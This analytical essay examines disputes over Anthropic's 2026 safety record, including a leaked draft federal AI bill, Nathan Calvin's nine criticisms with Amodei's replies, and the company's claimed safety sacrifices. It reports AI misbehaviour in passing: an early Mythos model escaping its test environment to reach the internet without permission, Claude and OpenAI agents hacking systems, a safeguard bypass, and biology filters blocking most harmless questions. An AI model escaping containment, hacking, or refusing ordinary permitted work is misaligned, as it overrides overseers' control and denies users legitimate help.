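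Mowshowitz thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because workplace and chemical accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. Even for a workplace, he notes, the government can get a temporary restraining order without notice, which in effect lets it stop the danger before the case is argued. He wants a similar formal power for AI, with a quick challenge in court afterward. He thinks the summer shutdown of Claude Fable 5 showed that the government already had such a power in practice, but used it in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies and confidence in American technology.

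Someone making a biological weapon would use a model early, while learning what to make and how, and the attack may follow months later. By the time an attack is imminent, the attacker may no longer need the model, and blocking it will achieve little. If the government blocks a harmless model by mistake, the company loses some weeks of sales. Anthropic had good reason to fear a government that might impose that real cost out of spite. But the FRONTIER Act addresses much of that fear through short time limits, a burden of proof on the secretary and court review, without making Commerce wait for a judge.

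Cimino also said that the draft would not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. This seems to conflict with the ban on suspensions by agencies other than the Commerce Department, although the ban would not affect most technology export controls, which Commerce runs. If he was right, officials could have repeated the summer shutdowns under the draft. Anthropic would then have made the formal procedure very demanding while remaining exposed to the informal one.

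### How much damage, and how soon

Cimino answered that Anthropic had taken the risk thresholds directly from California law. He added that they would not relieve companies of liability and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

The draft's figures do match those in California's SB 53, but SB 53 uses them to describe the risks a company must plan for, and gives nobody the power to block a model. The draft let the government intervene only if the danger met those figures and was also imminent. A threshold that is reasonable for deciding what belongs in a safety plan can be much too high for deciding when to intervene.

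Politico noted that none of the AI hacking incidents disclosed over the summer appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. TechCrunch thought the risks described in the draft were somewhat remote from the agent hacking that worried people in the industry. Mowshowitz accepted that any threshold is a compromise between worried people, who want it lower, and companies, which want it higher. He argued that its terms should change now that there were real cases, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

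Amodei's September essay shows the difficulty more clearly than any of these objections. The danger that persuaded him to call for a slowdown, an internet takeover, would do far more damage than the draft's threshold required, and cyberattacks are one of the three kinds of risk the draft covered. But few judges would call a danger 6 to 12 months away imminent, so the government could not have used the draft's blocking power against it until it was almost too late.

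### Overriding state law

Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only narrowly, and only in return for a very strong federal standard. He cited the Atomic Energy Act and the federal rules for high-risk medical devices as precedents. Under the draft, states would keep their whistleblower laws and their common law on liability, and he said any ambiguity in the wording favored the states. He also gave the political reason that some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing an AI law that doesn't limit regulation at either the state or the federal level.

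Mowshowitz replied that this was not a very strong federal standard, so the draft failed Anthropic's own test. Hashim counted Alex Bores among the draft's critics. Bores, a New York assembly member, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which the draft would have overridden. Anthropic's positions also conflicted. It had backed the Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluators, the kind of state law the draft would have preempted, and its head of state relations had told Politico that the company hoped states would keep passing stronger laws.

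Cimino conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the new version would make clearer that states have an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model, which would bring the text closer to the intent of the Advanced AI Framework. Days earlier, the company's spokesperson had told Politico that the bill represented the framework's proposals.

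### Evaluators and rules that can't change

Bullock objected to letting evaluators certify themselves. Without licenses or standards, he argued, they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Amodei warns of a similar race to the bottom among AI companies. The ban on payments that depend on the result wouldn't prevent such a race among evaluators, because a company could hire a different one next time. Mowshowitz adds that an evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only source of information from inside it.

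Cimino's promised revision might help, since states could set the standards that Commerce could not. But that would create a patchwork of state rules, which a federal law is supposed to avoid.

The draft also gave Commerce no way to tighten the rules as AI improved. With many state laws gone, only a new act of Congress could have tightened them. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding state protections should at least create a federal system that can evolve. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it had argued that regulators should be able to update their rules as the technology advances. Hashim called the omission indefensible, given that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive the next year. Cimino suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the remaining complaints.

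### Was it a reasonable start?

Anthropic thought so, and even Hashim considered the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. The draft would also have written outside evaluators into federal law, along with an explicit but narrow procedure for blocking a model.

People usually defend a modest bill by saying a stronger one can't pass, and Anthropic had some grounds for thinking so. Senate Republican leader John Thune was negotiating an AI safety bill with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Some safety groups and Senator Maria Cantwell were already complaining that it gave the government too small a role in reviewing models.

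In the House, though, the stronger FRONTIER Act already had three Republican sponsors. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that, before the leak, a top executive at OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, had endorsed the bill's plan for outside reviews. Endorsing a bill is easy while it sits in committee, and OpenAI might have fought the details later. But its public support for the audits made it hard for Anthropic to claim that it had to ask for less than the FRONTIER Act to keep the rest of the industry on board.

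Hashim worried more about timing. The FRONTIER Act dates from a June discussion draft, before the summer's incidents and resignations made AI safety a far more prominent issue. He thought those events had created an opening for a tougher federal law, and that a weak one could close it for years. He also quoted Mowshowitz's harsher conclusion about motive, that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than worried about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. That fear was understandable after the blacklisting and the shutdowns, but it was a poor basis for a law that would govern every frontier company under every future administration.

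## Calvin's nine criticisms and what Amodei conceded

The argument over the draft bill continued after Cimino's statement. On 19 October, Nathan Calvin wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, as Constantin reported. By then Calvin was objecting to a year of the company's conduct as well as to the bill.

Calvin works for Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 1047 in California, so he wants roughly the kind of law Anthropic says it wants. Amodei treated him as an ally. He called himself a fan of Calvin's investigative work and said he believed the comments came from an honest place. He wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size didn't get harsh criticism almost every day, because "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society." This was an unusually warm reply for a chief executive to give a critic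 five days before filing to sell shares. It had more than 800,000 views by the time Constantin wrote about it the same day.

### What Calvin was asking

Mowshowitz reduces Calvin's post to one question: what is Anthropic? An excitable Chinese account, 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), gives two possible answers. The public letters from Anthropic's executives suggest a safety organization that is ready to slow down on humanity's behalf, while Calvin's list suggests a company that wants to build superintelligence first.

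According to 新智元, Calvin also said that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's employees would have cited them as proof that OpenAI cared more about profit than about human lives.

OpenAI has already done some of the nine things Calvin criticizes. For example, it unveiled its own chip first, and Anthropic's staff don't seem to have treated that as a scandal. Imagining OpenAI in Anthropic's place is a much better test of the letter to Congress and the draft bill. People at Anthropic would probably have objected if OpenAI had blamed its models' break-ins on a badly configured test, or had quietly offered Congress a bill that made its own models hard to block.

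A defender of Anthropic could answer that the same act means different things at companies with different records. That is a reasonable way to judge people and companies, but it doesn't help much here, because Calvin was asking whether Anthropic still deserves its reputation, and a defender who answers this way assumes that it does.

### The nine points and Amodei's answers

The table follows the list and the summary of Amodei's answers that Mowshowitz published on 27 October.

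| | Calvin's point | Amodei's answer | Did he concede it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An in-house team to design chips | Ordinary business, begun before he called for a slowdown | No |
| 2 | Deals for $500 billion of computing power | Ordinary business, begun before the call | No |
| 3 | Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business, begun before the call | No |
| 4 | Massive internal spending on computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business, begun before the call | No |
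| 5 | Version 3 of the RSP, which dropped the promise to slow or stop alone | The company needed the flexibility | No |
| 6 | A weaker frontier compliance framework, with nothing binding on internal use of models | The company needed the flexibility | No |
| 7 | A letter to Congress blaming Claude's hacking on a misconfiguration | Anthropic could have handled it better | Yes |
| 8 | The remark that "you can't do safety from second place" | Anthropic could have handled it better | Yes |
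| 9 | The draft bill, which would override state laws and make models hard to block | Anthropic could have handled it better | Yes |

Amodei also argued more generally that a good fraction of what Calvin criticized follows from the race to the top, Anthropic's basic theory of how to make AI safer. He claimed that the sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety over the same year "far outweigh" Calvin's list.

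Calvin asked what Anthropic's priorities are, not whether it did more good than harm over the year, so weighing one list against the other doesn't quite answer him. A long list of good deeds can't settle his question unless a company with worse priorities would not have done them.

### What exactly he admitted

Early in the reply, Amodei agreed that "some of the examples you cite were mistakes by Anthropic," but he didn't specify there which ones. According to Mowshowitz, the admission covers the letter, the remark and the draft bill, and Amodei took responsibility for these.

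"Could have been handled better" is an elastic phrase, and it stretches differently over the three.

In its letter to Congress, Anthropic may have chosen its words carelessly or given the wrong explanation. The company had already backed away from the letter, and in August it had publicly blamed two faults in the models as well as its own security. So Amodei gave up very little by conceding this criticism in October.

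Even if Amodei regrets his remark about second place, he evidently still holds a milder version of the belief, since he makes his usual case for being at the frontier in the same reply.

The difference between bad handling and bad judgment matters most for the draft bill. Amodei's October wording could mean that Anthropic shared a rough text too early, which would be a procedural error, or that it asked Congress for the wrong law, which would be an error of judgment. He was more specific in December, when, according to 凤凰网, he said that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill and that the preemption clause was too broad. The second point concerns the bill's substance, and his October wording does not commit him to it.

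Amodei later said he had not read the draft, so in taking responsibility for the bill, at least, he was answering for his company rather than admitting to a decision of his own. A chief executive should do that, but it doesn't explain who approved the text, or why nobody stopped it at a company full of people who worry about catastrophic risk.

Mowshowitz's summary lists no new remedy for any of the three. Anthropic had withdrawn its explanation to Congress before Calvin wrote, and Cimino had promised to revise the preemption language. Mowshowitz read Cimino's statement as an offer to fix particular complaints at the margin, from someone who either didn't understand or wouldn't acknowledge the central problem with the bill and with the decision to circulate it. Amodei's reply the next day went further in tone, but Cimino's promised revision was still the only fix on offer.

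The three criticisms Amodei conceded were also the easiest to concede, because they concern what Anthropic told other people and don't require the company to train, test or use a model any differently. He defended Anthropic against every criticism that would require such a change.

### How many mistakes are too many

Amodei qualified the admission by arguing, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, that the correct rate of error is not zero. The company's performance can be acceptable even if the three items were mistakes, because a sensible process can still produce a wrong decision. A company that never said anything regrettable would probably have lawyers approve every sentence, and the public would learn much less from it.

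The argument depends on how much damage a mistake does. Suppose a proportion *p* of a company's documents contain a serious error, such an error does damage equivalent to *D* days of staff time, and a review that would catch it takes *c* days. The review is worth doing whenever *c* is less than *pD*. If one document in 50 has a serious error and a careful review takes ten days, the review is worth doing if an error does more than 500 days' worth of damage.

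An offhand comment after a White House event might fall below that line, but a letter to Congress about an AI system breaking into strangers' computers is well above it. A draft federal law that could govern every frontier company for years is so far above it that almost any amount of checking would be justified, and a company writes few such drafts. The argument is therefore a fairly good excuse for the remark but hardly any excuse for the bill.

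All three errors also favored Anthropic, though honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the company that makes them. The letter made Claude's behavior look better than it was, the remark made leading the race sound like a duty, and the draft would have protected Anthropic from the government. If each error had been equally likely to help or hurt the company, all three would have helped it one time in eight.

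That is weak evidence of bias, especially because Calvin picked the examples to make a case against Anthropic and had no reason to list occasions when the company was too hard on itself. But lobbyists and spokespeople at any company do feel pressure to favor their employer, and a company that expects the resulting errors can look for them before it sends the document.

### The defense of flexibility

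Many of Anthropic's critics would rank the rewritten RSP first among these criticisms, and Amodei conceded nothing on it. His argument for flexibility, at least in Mowshowitz's summary, conflates two things a company might want to be flexible about.

Anthropic might want to change its policy in response to evidence. Tests go out of date, some safeguards turn out to be useless, and better ones appear, so a policy with every detail fixed in 2023 would have become outdated. Hardly anyone disputes this, and Anthropic had revised the old RSP several times for such reasons without dropping the general promise to pause.

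Or it might want the freedom to respond to rivals, which Version 3 gave Anthropic by making most of the promise to delay depend on what competitors do. Karnofsky had openly defended that change in February. Anthropic had changed its mind about whether it would ever stop by itself, and calling this "flexibility" makes it sound like a technical adjustment.

Flexibility is a better defense of the compliance framework. That is the document California can enforce, so Anthropic has a reason to limit its promises there to what it is sure of. The fines are trivial for a company of its size, but a public finding that it had broken a safety law would not be.

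Calvin's complaint, though, was partly that Anthropic did this first. Amodei's theory is that rivals copy what the most responsible company at the frontier does, so he should expect them to copy Anthropic's convenient habits as well as its stricter ones. A competitor that wants to keep its more ambitious promises out of the reach of regulators can now point out that Anthropic does the same.

The defense also doesn't refute Calvin's point about internal use. A company may need room to change its rules on how staff use an unreleased model, but that doesn't mean it needs to have no binding rules.

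### Does competing at the frontier excuse any acceleration?

Amodei's answer on the chips, the contracts and the automated research is stronger than it first appears. If safety practices spread much better from the frontier, and staying there takes enormous computing power and substantial help from Claude, then Anthropic was following its strategy when it acquired them. Calvin may think the strategy is wrong, but these four items don't show that the company has abandoned it.

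In his November essay, Amodei explains the belief behind this. When he entered the field, people sometimes talked about building AI as if it were a roll of "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought this was fundamentally wrong, because the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Someone who believes that will care much more about who is at the frontier than about how many chips they have bought.

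The same purchases fit other strategies equally well. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long post on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) tries to infer the company's plan from its behavior. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It will then pause and use its lead for alignment research, and finally let AI improve itself the rest of the way and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else. Setting an example for other companies is at most a side effect of this plan, but a company following it would also hire chip designers, sign the contracts and put Claude to work on research, as Anthropic did.

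The four items about growth are probably the weakest evidence about motives on Calvin's list, although they look the most dramatic. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a company sincerely trying to lead a race to the top would build a chip team, and a 95% chance that a company that merely wanted to win would do so. A reader who thought the two descriptions equally likely should then go from 50% to about 49% confident in Anthropic's sincerity. If the sincere company had a 20% chance of circulating a bill like the leaked draft, and the other a 60% chance, the same reader should drop from 50% to 25%. These figures are invented, and Anthropic's supporters would choose more favorable ones for the bill.

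The remaining objection is that a strategy defined this way excuses any acceleration. A critic may ask what Anthropic could ever buy or build that Amodei would have to count against himself, if being at the frontier is good.

The objection has merit because a company can be right to compete and still compete too hard. Amodei defends the strategy "as a whole", while most of Calvin's points concern how much further and faster the company should go. The invented figures in the table below are percentage points of catastrophe risk.

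| Anthropic's position | Risk removed by its example | Risk added by its competition | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Just behind the leader | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Level with the leader | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Far ahead | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Amodei's main claim holds under these figures, since Anthropic's example does seven times as much good when the company is level with the leader as when it is far behind. But the figures don't justify pulling ahead. Once rivals and recruits are paying attention, extra speed adds little influence and continues to add danger.

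Amodei could reasonably reply that a large lead gives a company time for precautions, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, so being far ahead could be the safest position if Anthropic used the time well. But this argument depends on Anthropic using its lead for precautions, and CA23 predicts that the lead will be less than a month when it matters. If that prediction is right, Anthropic will have sped up the whole field and gained only a few weeks.

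So the strategy can be tested, though Amodei's reply doesn't propose a test. Several things would count against it:

- Anthropic gains a lead and doesn't use it for safety.
- Rivals copy its looser rules more readily than its strict ones.
- Lawmakers are prepared to go further than Anthropic asks them to.
- Safety research gets a shrinking share of the computing power that Anthropic buys.

The draft bill comes uncomfortably close to Calvin's third criticism, because the FRONTIER Act was already in the House with Republican sponsors when the draft leaked. To answer the fourth, Anthropic would only have to publish how much of its research spending goes to safety. A company that regards this spending as part of a safety strategy has good reason to disclose the figures, which would be a far better answer than calling the spending ordinary.

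### Whether the September essay changes the case

Amodei's point that the growth predates his call to slow down reasonably explains the chip team and the contracts. It is less convincing for Claude's share of the research and the spending that supports it, because a company decides again whether to use AI in its research every time it assigns a task or allocates chips for the month. If Amodei had changed his mind between August and October, Anthropic's use of Claude in August was no reason to continue unchanged in October.

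Amodei's change of mind was about automated research. He wanted the industry to gain time "before models reach critical levels of capability", as quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Automated research brings that point closer, so on his own account, points 3 and 4 describe Anthropic using up the time he wants the industry to have.

On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. The comparison is fair but slightly harsh, because the report came less than eight weeks after the essay, and research already under way would have produced much of the speed-up whatever Amodei wrote.

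Amodei could also say, with some justification, that he never offered to slow down alone. Karnofsky's argument against a unilateral pause is no weaker than it was in February, but it now justifies less. Before September, "we have to keep up" was enough to explain automated research within Amodei's strategy. Afterward, he needed to explain why the one activity he had singled out as dangerous should have no limit at Anthropic until other companies accepted one. Anthropic had options between stopping altogether and carrying on as before. It could have held Claude's share of the work steady for a few months, or announced a level it would not exceed without outside approval. The October reply defended the activity as ordinary, even though Amodei had just said publicly that it was getting out of hand.

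### Careless about safety, or not careful enough?

Readers of the exchange came away with quite different impressions, partly because two charges against Anthropic kept getting mixed up. One is that the company has deprioritized safety: it now gives up less for safety than it used to, or less than it claims. The other is that its efforts are insufficient and would not be enough to address the danger even if everyone there were doing their best.

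The charge that Anthropic has deprioritized safety requires different evidence from the charge that its safety efforts are insufficient. For the first, a critic has to compare Anthropic with its own past or its own statements, and the rewritten RSP, the letter and the draft bill all give grounds for doing so. The second depends on how dangerous AI is and what it would take to make it safe, so Anthropic's motives hardly matter. Amodei's list of sacrifices is a relevant answer to the first charge, but no such list could show that Anthropic has sacrificed enough.

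新智元 framed the exchange in Amodei's favor. It said Calvin had accused Anthropic of using safety as a cover for making money, and Amodei had answered by disclosing one company loss after another. On that framing Amodei clearly won, because a company that only wanted money would not have taken those losses. But in the summary above the story, the outlet asked a sharper question: if Anthropic has to win every round of the competition, how much can it still give up for safety?

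Mowshowitz was more divided. He called it "amazingly great" that Amodei had replied directly and at length, accepted that Anthropic had sacrificed a good deal, and didn't regard any of the sacrifices as a nefarious scheme. He added that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced the company's decision, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. Decisions made under such pressure can still be good, but they are weaker evidence of the company's priorities.

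Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic can be the best of the available companies and still not be good enough. Whether someone admires it depends largely on how hard they think AI safety is. If safety mainly takes competent people who care, Anthropic has some sloppy operations to clean up and could plausibly do so. If it takes much more than that, he thinks things look grim for everyone, and Anthropic's good intentions won't change that.

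On the draft bill, however, Mowshowitz also made the other charge. He took seriously the risk that officials would abuse the power to block models, but he thought Anthropic must know why the power was needed. So its preference for a slow court procedure looked to him like a choice to put business interests first. This is probably the most damaging criticism in the exchange, because Mowshowitz is often willing to give Anthropic credit.

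CA23 considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, but gives some support to Amodei's side of the argument. It lists among the points in the strategy's favor that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Those are two of the main things the race to the top is supposed to achieve, though someone can accept both and still conclude that they don't justify the risks.

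So8res (2026) sets a more demanding standard in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. So8res writes that the leaders of AI companies admit a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, but excuse themselves on the grounds that they can't stop the race and can run it more safely than the others. So8res isn't sure whether that is moral, but argues that anyone who takes on the job has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to "change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary.

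So8res doubts that Amodei is even being frank about those circumstances. In September, Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By So8res's account, Amodei talked instead about Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that description almost immediately. The exchange would have seemed familiar to anyone who already suspected Anthropic of playing down bad news. But people often dodge questions on television, and doing so is a much smaller fault than sending Congress a misleading letter.

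By So8res's standard, the chips and contracts on Calvin's list become barely tolerable, because a company that believes it can't stop the race may have to stay in it. The draft bill becomes the worst of the nine items, because a federal law is Anthropic's most direct way to change the circumstances for everyone, and it would have let Anthropic slow down without falling behind. The company had spent months talking to Congress about such a law, and when congressional offices asked for a written text, it gave them one that its chief executive hadn't read.

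## The nine costly decisions Amodei cited

Amodei answered Calvin's nine criticisms with nine decisions from the same year, which he claimed had strong safety benefits and were very costly to Anthropic commercially. The costs matter to his argument as much as the benefits, because a company that cares only about money can still say it cares about safety, but should be unwilling to lose much money to show it.

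### What a sacrifice can prove

A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere actor would lose too much by imitating it. An expensive act doesn't qualify if an insincere actor would recoup the expense. Suppose a company loses $1 billion in sales by holding back a product. If a purely selfish company would recover only $600 million from the same decision, through better publicity, easier recruiting and friendlier regulators, it would lose $400 million overall and wouldn't do it. Observers could infer that the company that did it wanted something besides money. But if the selfish company would recover $1.2 billion, it would hold the product back too, so the decision wouldn't show sincerity.

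Outsiders rarely know how much a selfish company would get back. If the amount is equally likely to be anything between zero and $1.5 billion, it exceeds the $1 billion cost one time in three, so a selfish company would make the sacrifice one time in three. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the company is sincere, and who is sure that a sincere company would make the sacrifice, should then end up 75% confident, which is a large change for a single decision but well short of proof.

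The company must also have had a real choice and known roughly what it was giving up, because an unexpected loss is poor evidence of its priorities.

The table lists the nine decisions in the order Mowshowitz gives them, with the most obvious reason a selfish company might have had for each.

| | Decision | Cost to Anthropic | Selfish reason to do it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Political goodwill, at a time when AI regulation was unpopular | The laws make rivals do what Anthropic already does |
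| 2 | Strict biology safeguards | Frustrated customers and blocked research | Avoiding blame for an attack |
| 3 | Holding back Mythos-class models from February to June | Part of a lead of several months | Publicity for a model too dangerous to sell |
| 4 | The June essay on AI policy | Little, unless lawmakers act on it | A reputation for candor |
| 5 | Refusing two military uses of Claude | Government and defense business | Loyalty from staff and recruits |
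| 6 | Supporting export controls on chips | Friction with chip makers | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| 7 | Refusing to sell to companies controlled from China | Several hundred million dollars in revenue | Keeping Claude away from rivals who might copy it |
| 8 | Long risk reports and model documentation | Staff time and some embarrassment | Reassuring customers and regulators |
| 9 | 5% of the company for a public benefit fund | About $48 billion in shares, on paper | Good press before a share sale |

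### Biology safeguards

Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's first Mythos-class model for the general public, blocked almost every question about biology at its release on 9 June. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) explains that small AI systems called classifiers check each request against written rules about which biology is too dangerous to discuss. If a classifier flags the request, Fable 5 hands it to an older, less capable Claude model, a step Anthropic calls a fallback.

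Dangerous biology and useful biology look much alike. Making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. Dangerous requests are also rare, so even a good filter mostly stops innocent people. In an invented example, if 10 of every million biology questions came from people planning an attack, a filter that caught all 10 and wrongly stopped 5% of the rest would block about 50,000 harmless questions. Anthropic's filter at launch was far less precise than the one in this example.

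Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules. On 6 August it announced that the new version had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. In the invented example, that would reduce the 50,000 harmless questions to 7,500. The new rules still block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. One observer joked that Fable 5 still refused to answer basic biology questions.

The safeguards lose Anthropic customers only to the extent that they are stricter than its rivals', and that loss is real but hard to measure. Amodei says that rivals sometimes use the safeguards as a selling point against Anthropic, as Constantin reported. But those rivals have similar problems. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, and offers vetted institutions a less restricted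 service. Anthropic also makes exceptions, and told applicants to its call for rare-disease research projects that work likely to trigger the classifiers might qualify for one.

Anthropic's own tests found that the model could give someone trying to make a biological weapon "significant uplift". On 10 September the company described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that might have supported such weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), so the five cases may not include any attempted attack. Even so, preventing one attack could justify frustrating biologists for years. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, noted that Anthropic had blocked the scientists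 voluntarily and that no law had required it to. The company deserves credit for that, but it could also choose to stop.

A suspicious customer might wonder whether Anthropic blocks other people's biology work so that it can do its own. Eight days after the threat report, Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) revealed that the company had a laboratory. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) later described the company's own drug discovery programs, some of them for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, and partnerships with six organizations, including Bristol Myers Squibb.

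The timing doesn't fit that suspicion well, because Anthropic loosened the filter in August, while it was building up its drug work. A company trying to keep drug discovery to itself would also be unlikely to help six others with it. But Anthropic now decides which biologists get exemptions while competing with some of them, and an outside body could make those decisions with less conflict of interest.

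A selfish company would also have wanted some protection, because a biological attack traced to its model could ruin it. But it would probably have tuned the filter properly before launch instead of blocking nearly everything for two months. The excess strictness is therefore better evidence of sincerity than the safeguards themselves, although haste could also explain it.

### Holding back Mythos

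Amodei says Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* reports that Anthropic announced on 7 April that Mythos was too powerful for public release. In internal tests, the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, some of which human reviewers had missed for decades. An early version had also escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet without permission and emailed the supervising researcher to report its success. Anthropic restricted the model to about 50 vetted cybersecurity partners in a program called Project Glasswing.

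"We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May. At that rate, if selling Mythos earlier had raised revenue by 10% for three months, the company would have gained about $1.2 billion in revenue. The 10% is a guess, and the rate was much lower in February, so the true figure could be well under $1 billion. It could also be higher if Anthropic lost customers it would otherwise have kept for years. Four months overstates the delay, because any new model needs some testing before release.

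The partners got a two-month head start over the general public. They also had about six months before a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic's account in early October. How much this temporary advantage helped the defenders depends on how many flaws they fixed in that time.

Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* has some sympathy with cynics who think Anthropic called Mythos dangerous in order to sell it, but accepts that the model was probably better at finding security flaws and that the cautious rollout was justified. Stratechery is a business newsletter that is generally hard on the company. Announcing that a product is too dangerous to sell is very good advertising, but a company that wanted only the advertising could have released the model after two weeks.

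Anthropic's safeguards also failed to satisfy the government. On 10 June someone published a technique that allegedly got around Fable 5's protections, and two days later the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because the ban covered some of Anthropic's employees, the company had to switch both models off for everyone. Anthropic reviewed the technique and thought it exposed only minor, known flaws. If the government was right, Anthropic was too incautious and should have waited longer, but that wouldn't show that the delay was a publicity stunt.

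A more awkward problem is that delaying a model's release to customers doesn't stop the company's own staff from using it. An AI company that gives up sales but keeps using its best model for research loses money without necessarily losing its technical lead.

### The dispute with the Department of War

On 26 February, two days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause AI development unilaterally, Amodei refused to lift the company's restrictions on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei said the Department of War would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026).

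Amodei opposed mass domestic surveillance on principle, and argued that it was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He opposed fully autonomous weapons for now, because current models are too unreliable and proper oversight does not exist, but he thought such weapons might prove critical to national defense. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but the department had not accepted.

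The refusal was narrower than many people assumed. Amodei was proud that Anthropic had been the first frontier company on the government's classified networks, and said it had never objected to any particular military operation. Neither of the disputed uses had ever been in its contracts, and as far as he knew, the restrictions hadn't slowed the military's adoption of Claude.

The department had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, label it a supply-chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the safeguards. Amodei noted that the last two threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it. He wrote that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request." Within days the department applied the supply-chain risk label, which it had never before used on an American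 company.

The designation limited the use of Anthropic's products by military agencies and defense contractors. A federal court issued an injunction in March, but in early June Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, refused to lift the designation. The case was still unresolved when *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described it.

This is the most convincing item on Amodei's list because he knew what Anthropic stood to lose before he refused. Anthropic's revenue grew enormously over the following months, so the dispute may seem to have done little damage, but in February a company could reasonably have feared losing far more than one customer. A selfish company could have signed and relied on the phrase "any lawful use" to put the responsibility on the government. Some of its staff would have been angry, and a few might have resigned. It is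 hard to believe that this would have hurt the company more than an open fight with the Pentagon.

The safety benefit is much less certain. According to The Next Web, the Pentagon signed deals with competitors that accepted fewer restrictions. If those competitors' models now do the work Claude would have done, Anthropic avoided taking part but didn't prevent very much. The episode also went badly for the race to the top, because Anthropic took a conspicuous stand as a frontier developer, at great risk, and rivals used the opportunity to win its customer.

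### The public benefit fund

On paper, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is the largest cost. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval. At the $965 billion valuation investors gave Anthropic in May, those shares would be worth about $48 billion.

The board may, but need not, add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion and Anthropic reaches $2 trillion. If each step is half the original baseline, Anthropic has passed two steps and the fund could hold 9%. If the steps compound, the second comes only at $2.25 trillion and the fund could hold 7%.

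The Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes the fund alongside other giving by Anthropic's founders and employees. The founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and about half of employees take part in a program that matches the shares they pledge. Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares, counting the new fund, will go to the public good.

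The fund had paid out very little of its $48 billion when Amodei cited it three days after the announcement, though paying out the full amount would be extraordinarily generous. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic still controls the shares it transferred. Other shareholders bear the cost only when the fund sells the shares or gives them away. Anthropic chose this structure over a conventional charity because it wanted the freedom to switch between kinds of giving, but it ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

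The fund also has little to do with making AI safe, although Amodei introduced his nine decisions as having strong safety benefits. Anthropic's examples are large donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, a problem it had already committed $200 million to study and address. These may be excellent causes, but none would make a model less likely to escape control, and Anthropic does its safety research in-house.

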